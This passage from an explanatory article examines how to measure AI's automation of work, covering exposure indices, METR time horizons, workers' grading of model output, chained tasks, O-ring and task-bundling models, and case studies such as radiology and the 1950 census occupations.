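Researchers can also disagree about which occupations AI affects most. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate in the long run, such as how much digital training data exists and how much the work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. But according to Schaal, two older indices, one based on patents and the other on AI benchmarks, have a correlation of only 0.31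 with each other. A forecaster using one of these older indices could expect quite different occupations to reach a 50 percent threshold first than a forecaster using the other.

### Success on longer tasks

Exposure scores are judgments about what AI could do. METR instead has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 percent time horizon. It is how long people take to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

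Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. Typically about four professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. It then fits a curve for each AI system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. A more capable system has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α = 7 and β = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the system has a 27 percent chance of success on tasks twice that long.

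GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite contained few very long tasks. In May 2026, METR began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

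*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

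A time horizon of a week does not mean that AI can do half of all week-long work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times start with little knowledge of the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. Unlike most paid work, the tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. Turning a horizon into a share of work would also require knowing how many hours people spend on tasks of each length.

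The same page gives a rule for deciding what counts as one task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide up the problems. Debugging a complex system for a week can be a single long task, because each repair exposes new faults that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. O*NET's task statements do not follow such a rule, so one statement can cover many separate tasks or only part of one.

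Human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks barely got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but got steadily harder outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimated horizons also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20 percent.

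The gap between benchmarks and everyday work may be much larger than these errors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons by converting scores from a different index, so the ratios are rough, but their direction fits METR's own warning about clean tasks.

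### Workers' grades for AI output

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of work. They asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on realistic examples of O*NET tasks. A preliminary version of the paper, from March 2026, described a continuing project covering more than 10,000 tasks, and the July version reports more than 60,000 grades on 6,648 tasks. The workers considered 60 percent of the outputs usable without editing, 49.7 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's.

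The 60 percent covers only tasks for which the researchers estimated that a language model would save at least 10 percent of the time, and it is an average over old and small models as well as the best ones. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8 percent, although that figure is based on only 600 grades. Installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, 69 percent, but the sample there excluded purely physical work.

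Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. When a task took people ten times as long, the rate dropped by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60 percent to roughly 53 percent. Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope four times as steep from METR's data, which would lower a 60 percent success rate to about 34 percent. In METR's results, a better model suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length, while in the workers' grades it becomes somewhat better at tasks of every length.

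Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation for the difference than METR's shortest tasks or errors in the workers' time estimates. METR's tasks, unlike many office tasks, have definite right answers. Leaving out the shortest ones hardly changed METR's slope, and the time estimates would have to be off by an implausibly large factor, typically 5.5, to explain the difference.

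Another possible reason is the set-up, which gave each model all the information it needed in the prompt and asked for at most 700 words. A worker may spend most of a week-long task finding information and talking to people. If the prompt already includes the results, the model's task is much shorter than the one whose length the worker estimated, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. The researchers argue that the word limit, at least, would have had the opposite effect by making long tasks harder.

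A flat curve also makes the length of task AI can do depend heavily on the required success rate. In mid-2024, the best models could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 60 percent success. Even by late 2025, they could not do tasks longer than about five minutes with 80 percent success. Whether AI can do an hour-long task therefore depends on how many failures the employer will accept.

For the same reason, a doubling time can exaggerate progress. If the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement greatly increases the task length at which it crosses 60 percent. Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 2.7 months, down from 3.8 months in the preliminary version, but they prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

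### Chains of short tasks

Many long tasks consist of short steps that each depend on the one before. If AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability 0.95 to the power of n, which is about 90 percent for two steps and 36 percent for twenty. To complete all twenty steps half the time, it would need to get each one right about 96.6 percent of the time.

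The share automated depends on whether the task list contains a project's steps or the whole project. Suppose a task counts as automated when AI succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, and AI meets that threshold on each of a project's twenty steps but not on the whole project. The share automated is then 100 percent if the list has a line for each step, and 0 percent if it has one line for the whole project.

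The usual reply is that workers make mistakes too, and long projects succeed because people find and correct the mistakes. AI could do the same. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and allows one more attempt with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8 percent of the time, and the chain of twenty steps succeeds 79 percent. With a perfect check, the chain would succeed 95 percent of the time.

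This works best where checking is easy, as in programming, where a developer can run tests automatically. It is harder for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a checker has to score work. If people do the checking instead, their time still counts as human work in a share measured by hours.

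The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures cluster in this way, trying again would not help with the tasks it always fails, but the figure of 36 percent is too pessimistic. In the extreme case, AI would get every step wrong in 5 percent of projects and every step right in the others, so it would complete 95 percent of projects while still averaging 95 percent per step.

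AI's success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if tasks were simple chains of independent steps. If a task ten times as long had ten times as many independent steps, a success rate of 60 percent on the shorter task would fall to 0.6 percent on the longer one. The estimated rate on the longer task is instead about 53 percent based on workers' grades and about 34 percent based on METR's data. AI may be correcting some of its own errors, or longer tasks may contain fewer dependent steps than their length suggests. Neither study separates these explanations, so the only reliable way to find out whether AI can do a long project is to test it on the whole project.

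## Why can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

The share of jobs automated trails the share of tasks automated because a single task that AI can't do keeps a whole job out of the count. The size of the gap depends on how many tasks each job has and which jobs contain the tasks AI can't do. Employers may also have good reasons to keep a worker after AI has taken over most of her tasks.

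### From most tasks to most jobs

Suppose every job has twenty tasks, and AI can do each one with probability q, independently of the others. AI can then do every task in a share q^20 of jobs. If it can do half of all tasks, it can do only about one job in a million. At 90 percent of tasks it can do 12 percent of jobs, and it must reach 96.6 percent of tasks to do half of all jobs.

Turning this into years requires a guess about how fast q rises. A common choice is a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top:

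ln(q / (1 − q)) = r t

Here t is the number of years since AI became able to do half of all tasks, and r sets how fast q rises. If q took five years to rise from 10 to 50 percent, r is 0.44 and q reaches 96.6 percent after another 7.6 years. That would be the gap between "most tasks" and "most jobs".

| Tasks per job | Share of tasks AI must be able to do before it can do half of all jobs | Years after "most tasks" |
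|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 87.1% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 96.6% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 11.3 |

Beyond the first few tasks, each doubling of the number of tasks adds about 1.6 years to the delay. The delay is also proportional to the assumed five years q takes to rise from 10 to 50 percent, so halving that time would halve every figure in the last column.

The assumption that tasks are independent is too strong, because an AI system that can draft a contract can usually draft a letter too. If a job's twenty tasks fell into five groups of four, and AI learned each group all at once, the delay would be the same as for a job with five tasks, 4.3 years instead of 7.6. If AI learned all twenty together, there would be no delay. Splitting each of the twenty tasks into five pieces would also add much less than the 3.7 years in the table, since the pieces of one task tend to be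 about equally hard.

There is some evidence that automation clusters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a workflow when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. Their data cover what people use AI for, and people may hand over neighbouring steps together just for convenience, so the pattern is weaker evidence of what AI can do.

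The delay can also be longer than the independent case suggests if almost every job keeps one task that AI can't do, such as taking legal responsibility for the result. When AI can do 95 percent of all tasks, it can do 36 percent of jobs if the tasks are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. To convert a date for tasks into a date for jobs, a forecaster therefore has to know which jobs contain the tasks AI can't do.

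### When the quality of each task multiplies

The calculation so far covers only what AI could do. Whether an employer would want to replace the worker depends on how the tasks in a job affect one another.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go well for the result to be worth anything. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to the tasks of a single worker. A job has n tasks, and its output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. The worker has h hours, and the quality of a task is the time she spends on it multiplied by her productivity, a. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ, which leaves the worker more time for the others. If the firm automates k tasks and she divides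 her time evenly among the rest, then:

output = θ^k × (a h / (n − k))^(n − k)

In a simple example, a worker has five tasks and five hours, and her quality on each task equals the number of hours she spends on it. Without machines, she spends an hour on each task, and her output is 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8.

| Tasks automated | Hours she spends on each remaining task | Output |
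|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.05 |
| 5 | none left | 0.33 |

With three tasks automated, the machines contribute 0.8 cubed, or 0.51, and the worker contributes 2.5 squared, or 6.25, so output is 3.2 times its original level. With all five automated, output falls to 0.8 to the fifth power, about a third of the original, because no worker is left to make up for the machines' weaker work. Gans and Goldfarb call the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the "focus" mechanism.

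One of the model's three results is that a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately, because automating one changes the value of automating the others. When the worker does all five tasks, she reaches a quality of 1 on each. When only one is left for her, she reaches 5 on it, so automating that last task raises output only if the machine's quality is above 5.

Another result is that firms may automate several tasks at once even if machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine in the example costs 0.96 units of output. Automating one task adds only 0.95 units, so the firm wouldn't do it. Automating two adds 1.96 units for a cost of 1.92, so the firm would go straight from automating no tasks to automating two.

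A worker's income can also rise when machines take over part of her job, because the tasks she keeps are worth more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure indices, which add up the scores of separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. An index would rate the worker in the example as 60 percent exposed once three of her tasks are automated, which is when she is most productive.

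The size of the gain depends on the generous assumption that work improves in proportion to the time spent on it. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a contract is unlikely to make it five times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of the time spent, automating three tasks would raise output by 28 percent, and automating two would raise it most, by 38 percent. The comparison with full automation also assumes only one copy of the machine, but software is easy to copy. Ten fully automated copies would together produce slightly more than the worker does with three machines, if buyers would accept many poor versions in place of a few good ones.

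Higher output per worker also doesn't determine how many workers a firm needs. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might then do more and better work, or there might be less legal work for them and fewer lawyers.

Whether employment rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose output per worker rises to 3.2 times its old level and the price falls in proportion, to about 31 percent of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers purchase 1.8 times as much and the firm needs 44 percent fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, they purchase 5.7 times as much and the firm needs 79 percent more workers.

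A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks if lower costs raise demand enough for the work that remains. According to Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold so much better. He also found that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of full-time equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000. According to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google staff, demand for tellers eventually declined because of online banking and lower use of cash.

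### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring model assumes that the worker keeps every task that isn't automated. An employer could instead split the job, giving some tasks to AI and paying a person to do the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) focuses on the cost of that split. In its model, a job has two tasks. AI can assist with one of them while a person still provides the whole service, or it can do that task alone while a person does only the other.

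A job is a weak bundle of tasks when splitting it costs little. AI then takes over one task and the job narrows, and workers lose out if demand for the product doesn't rise enough as prices fall. A job is a strong bundle when its tasks are hard to reassign separately. AI then makes the worker better at the job, and she still sells the complete service and keeps more of the revenue.

Luis Garicano's *The task is not the job* gives travel agents and accounting as examples. Booking flights and comparing hotel prices was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment of travel agents in the US is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. Those who remain moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. In accounting, the easily separated work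 and the rest belong to different occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of bookkeeping clerks, who mostly record transactions, to fall by 6 percent over the decade to 2034, and employment of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 percent. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated a 94 percent chance of automation for accountants and auditors.

Legal responsibility can keep a job's tasks together. An accountant signs an audit that a bank will rely on, and the bank needs someone to hold responsible if the audit is wrong. When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is also hard to tell whose mistake caused the damage. A firm that split the work this way would have to decide who bears the risk.

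A job can also survive because its tasks share context. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. In customer service, a call that starts as a routine question can turn into a delicate complaint, and nobody knows beforehand which calls will. Yanhui Wu, Garicano's co-author, spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that passing conversations back and forth between AI and staff would take too much coordination.

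Workers also learn how to do some tasks by doing others. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If a hospital removed scan reading from the job, junior radiologists might never learn to check the AI that does it.

These forces vary in strength and can weaken over time. The advantage of shared context depends on people continuing to use it when AI offers them an answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which a patient's clinical history improved radiologists' readings most in the cases where it had the most to offer. When the AI's result appeared alongside the history, that relationship reversed. Some loss was expected, because better information from the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual loss was about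 2.6 times what that would justify.

Better software could also make it cheaper to pass work between people and machines. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk, Garicano considers this kind of unbundling the real threat to workers, because it could leave only "shells of jobs" that many more people could do. The summary also says there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Useful forecasts would require measuring the cost of splitting a job before employers try it, rather than calling a bundle weak after most of the jobs have gone, as with travel agents.

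### Radiologists and the 1950 census

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do the job better within five to ten years. He later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Radiology looked easy to automate because it involves digital images and repeatable tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists.

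Demand for radiologists rose anyway. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, reports that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000. According to a market report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), a shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists.

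Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, according to Mousa's figures. Even if AI did all of that work and no one checked it, 64 percent of their hours would remain. Hospitals could then manage with about a third fewer radiologists, unless the amount of imaging rose by 56 percent. AI would have automated 36 percent of the work if measured by hours, but none of it if measured by jobs.

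Radiology is a weaker example of a job surviving automation than it first appears, because AI has not yet automated even the reading of scans. Only 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all, and models can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. The case does show that beating specialists on a benchmark is a poor predictor of when a job will disappear.

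Radiologists' jobs also have unusual legal protection from automation. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that radiologists face one of the highest rates of malpractice lawsuits and that some insurers refuse to cover any malpractice caused by AI. This fits the idea that liability keeps a job's tasks bundled together. It also means that radiology is weak evidence about jobs such as copywriting and translation, where clients rarely sue.

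Bessen looked at the longer term, tracing what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census (later accounts usually say 270). He found only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 others disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete, leaving about 232. Even elevator operators disappeared slowly, because the automatic elevator dates from 1900 but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable riding in one.

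In 2013, Frey and Osborne, working with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged 37 occupations to be fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Bessen also followed up on that study and found that none of these occupations had been completely automated by 2016. Declaring a milestone in 2013 based on those judgments would have been premature, at least if the milestone required AI to actually replace people.

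The census finding is narrow because it counts an occupation as surviving if anyone still works in it, so the travel agents would count as survivors despite losing more than half their number. The finding also depends on how automation is defined. Bessen lists telegraph operators under obsolescence, though they too lost their jobs to technology. The technologies of 1950 to 2010 each took over a limited range of tasks, while AI developers aim for systems that can do nearly all tasks. Bessen wrote that new AI might be able to automate whole jobs, though he thought this unlikely for more than a few occupations in the near future.

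### Jobs that shrink or disappear suddenly

Employers may still hire fewer people into a job that survives. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of young workers in exposed jobs declined mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, cites research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that found a similar pattern at firms that had adopted AI. Junior employment fell mostly because hiring slowed, while promotions of existing staff rose.

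Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a senior lawyer might keep all her responsibilities and use AI for the research she once gave to a junior colleague. Bessen describes a similar change in publishing in the 1980s, when graphic designers began to compose pages themselves with desktop publishing software instead of sending their drawings to typesetters. Afterward, there were more designers and fewer typesetters.

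Bessen found that, in US occupations that used computers, average computer use was associated with employment growth of about 1.7 percent a year since 1980. The figure fell to 0.45 percent once he accounted for jobs lost in other occupations in the same industry. A study of only the people who use a new tool will therefore miss much of the harm, which falls on colleagues in other jobs.

People who stay in the job may also be paid less. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast accounting, where technology took over supporting tasks but not the expert work, with ride-hailing, where it replaced the expertise itself. Navigation software lets far more people drive for a living, so the job remains but its skill is no longer scarce. When technology instead removes a clerk's easier tasks, Gans notes, the clerk may earn more, but fewer people may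 qualify for the job.

A job can also disappear all at once. Imas supposes that automating a task requires a $10 million investment. If nineteen other tasks remain, the firm still has to pay the worker, but if the task is the last one left, automating it saves the whole wage. The incentive to automate is therefore strongest for the last task. A reader of Imas's essay extended this argument, predicting that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until they were suddenly no longer needed.

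In the five-task example, if machines cost nothing and their quality rises steadily, output is highest with four tasks automated while quality is between 1.25 and 5. During that period, 80 percent of tasks are automated but no jobs are. When quality passes 5, both shares jump to 100 percent. A firm that counted the wage it would save would switch sooner, but still abruptly. Across the whole economy the change would probably be smoother, since firms face different costs and laws. Even so, a low count of automated jobs would be a poor reason to expect the count to stay low.

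Finally, the argument that complementary tasks protect workers applies mainly to jobs that have many of them. Imas's main example of a job without that protection is long-haul trucking. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes they mostly just drive, while other people load the truck and arrange the delivery. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on a limited set of routes. Many warehouse jobs, such as picking and packing, are similarly narrow. A management consultant has seven or eight tasks, including research, presentations and dealing with clients. Exposure indices rate the consultant as more exposed than the truck driver, but Imas thinks the driver's job is in more danger.

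A list of tasks can hide how narrow a job is, because O*NET lists about twenty tasks for an average occupation even when one of them fills most of the day. To identify jobs that consist of a few core tasks, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimated each task's share of the work in its occupation from survey answers about how often workers do 12,495 O*NET tasks. These shares represent working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long. For a driver who spends ten hours on the road and five minutes on the logbook, that assumption would make the job look more varied, and therefore safer from automation, than it is.

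## What happens to the count when firms reorganise work around AI?

The calculations so far hold jobs and task lists fixed while AI improves. In practice, firms rearrange work to suit AI, which can bring a milestone forward. They also give people new work, which can delay a milestone or, under some ways of counting, make it impossible to reach.

### Automating several steps at once

A data scientist might ask AI to find data, analyse it and write a report, then check only the finished report. Demirer and colleagues call such a sequence of steps a chain. In their model, a worker can do each step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one, so the earlier steps take no human time.

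The drawback is that a mistake anywhere spoils the whole chain. Suppose AI gets step i right with probability qᵢ, one check takes t minutes, and the worker tries again until the output is right. The expected time for a chain of n steps is then:

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The table gives the figures for one of their examples, with the paper's units of time read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
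|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decided on each step separately, it would give AI only step 3, and the work would take 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps as a chain, only about 26 percent of attempts succeed, so the worker needs 3.9 attempts on average. Each attempt takes only a four-minute check, so the total is 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI all three steps, including step 2, which on its own takes a person about half as long as it would take with AI.

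Step 2 belongs in the chain because it connects steps 1 and 3. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if a person did step 2 by hand. Adding step 1 makes the chain worthwhile because that step takes a person 25 minutes and AI rarely fails at it.

Comparing people with AI one step at a time would lead the firm to give AI a third of the steps and save 9 percent of the 39 minutes the work takes by hand. The firm instead gives AI all three steps and saves 60 percent. This saving depends on being able to check the whole chain in four minutes. If the check took more than about nine, giving AI all three steps would be slower than giving it only a third. A report based on an analysis that nobody has looked at could easily take that long to check.

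Chains can also make automation speed up suddenly. In an example with only steps 2 and 3, AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easier step and the time gradually falls to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, AI does both steps, so the share of steps it carries out jumps from 50 to 100 percent, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement saves more time than all the improvement before it.

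*Workflows and Automation* describes a similar pattern with a different cause. Workers learn from doing related tasks, so they may keep doing some automatable ones to stay good at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in a group then adds little output, while automating the remaining ones adds much more.

The order of the steps matters too. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, AI is fairly good at two steps out of four and bad at the other two. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both, which is half of the steps. An earlier version of the paper, released in February 2026, compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research and prepares slides and examples in one block, whereas a tutor does these things between a student's questions. A firm that could rearrange a workflow to group AI's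 steps might therefore automate more of it without better AI, though the order is fixed in their model.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order in which people do their tasks, which O*NET does not record. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, and used a catalogue of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. They matched the steps to records of what people use Claude for. Chains averaged 1.45 steps in occupations and 1.16 in business processes, which is short but longer than in randomly reshuffled data.

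AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task just before or after it. The effect fell to between 4 and 6 points after the researchers controlled for occupation or type of activity, and tasks two places away then made no clear difference. There is weaker evidence that the order of tasks matters. AI did a smaller share of the steps in business processes where the steps suited to it were scattered. The February version reported the same for occupations, but in the October version that effect is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. All of these results are correlations, and they reflect how firms organise work now, because too little time has passed for redesigned jobs to show up in the data.

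### Jobs with new boundaries

Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, even when the worker is using only one. A university pays a professor's wage while the professor wipes the board, because bringing in a cleaner mid-lecture would cost more. Splitting work into narrower jobs wastes less skill but adds handovers between workers.

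In the paper's numerical example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work to another worker takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The cost of a job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any handover. The cheapest arrangement gives the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another, and costs 18. Using three workers would cost 18.5.

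If AI now writes notes that cut the longer handover from 3 hours to 2, three workers cost 15.5, so the firm splits the first job in two. There are then three jobs instead of two, although AI has not automated any of the three tasks. If AI later learned to do the first task by itself, it could do one job in three, whereas under the old arrangement it could not have done any. The narrower the jobs, the sooner AI reaches a milestone based on jobs.

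Gans reaches the same conclusion in his model of task bundling, in which workers who take over a task must reconstruct what the previous worker knew. AI that only reduces this loss of context can change the boundaries of jobs without automating any tasks. Automation can also change them, since a machine with a standard interface tends to split a job, while one that only someone with the right context can operate may broaden it. Gradual changes of this kind can considerably alter what jobs involve while saving firms very little, so cost or productivity figures may not reveal them.

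Counting is also difficult when a senior lawyer keeps all her responsibilities while her junior colleague's job disappears. Suppose the junior had ten tasks, AI can do eight, and the senior takes on the other two. The junior's job is gone even though AI can't do all of it. This loss would appear in a count of lost jobs but not in a count of jobs that AI can do in full. A rule that only the senior lawyer may do certain work protects her job, but it could also make her the natural person to take over the junior's remaining tasks.

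Redrawn jobs are also hard to match with old ones. Gans imagines a hospital where radiologists read scans and advise other doctors, while technical staff check the quality of the work. If AI reads the scans, the hospital could combine advising doctors and supervising the AI in one job, or hire a specialist for each. A statistician would have to decide which of these jobs, if any, was still "radiologist". In an earlier version of his bundling paper, Gans argued that research that holds job boundaries fixed can get the direction of a change in pay wrong.

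Freelance job postings provide some evidence that employers are combining tasks in new ways. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, sorted the work in postings into more than 400 standard tasks. Postings that involved AI asked for only slightly more tasks than others, but they more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for AI postings were also about 52 percent higher than those for other postings in the same category and month.

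Chin and colleagues cite another OpenAI report, which looked at work-related ChatGPT messages about tasks specific to an occupation. In 43.5 percent of those messages, the task traditionally belonged to an occupation other than the user's. Both companies sell services that benefit from this kind of change. A freelance project is also not a job, and postings that involve AI may combine unusual tasks simply because the clients want new kinds of product.

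### Pay when the mix of tasks changes

Automating a task can change who earns what even if no job disappears or changes its boundaries. Suppose two lawyers each spend half their time on documents and half with clients, and their pay is proportional to their average skill across the two. One scores 9 on documents and 5 on clients, and the other scores 5 and 9, so both average 7. If AI takes over the documents and both lawyers spend all their time with clients, the first lawyer's score falls to 5 and the second's rises to 9. The first lawyer's pay falls by 29 percent and the second's rises by 29 percent, while the occupation's average pay stays the same.

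Freund and Mann (2025) modelled this effect in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. They grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. They then estimated workers' skills from wages and career choices in a long-running US survey. Only 2 percent of occupations spend more than half their time on a single category, so most workers have something else to do if AI takes over one kind of task.

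Their model projects how language models would change pay in the most exposed occupations, such as office and administrative work. People who chose these jobs because they were good at processing information tend to leave and earn less. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others tend to stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into these occupations after AI removes the tasks that had kept them out. Average pay in these occupations rises, partly because different people work in them.

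These projections assume that the price of each occupation's output stays the same, so they leave out the fall in pay that could follow if AI made office work much cheaper. In an April 2026 revision, Freund and Mann let the whole economy adjust and found that moderate exposure benefits workers on average. Changes in pay also affect any milestone that weights tasks by current wages, because the share automated can then change even if AI has not.

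### New work replaces automated work

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that the idea of "economically valuable work" is itself the problem. Once technology outperforms people at some kind of work, he says, that work becomes less valuable, and people mostly stop doing it and find something else to do. Hardly anyone a thousand years ago could have imagined a software developer or a management consultant. He therefore finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it.

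Togelius also imagines taking a modern language model, a computer and a large battery back to the distant past. The model could not milk cows, harvest wheat or build a boat, and there would be little demand for its advice. The same system could therefore be much closer to AGI when measured against today's work than against medieval work. He concludes that AGI is a useless concept, not just a badly defined one.

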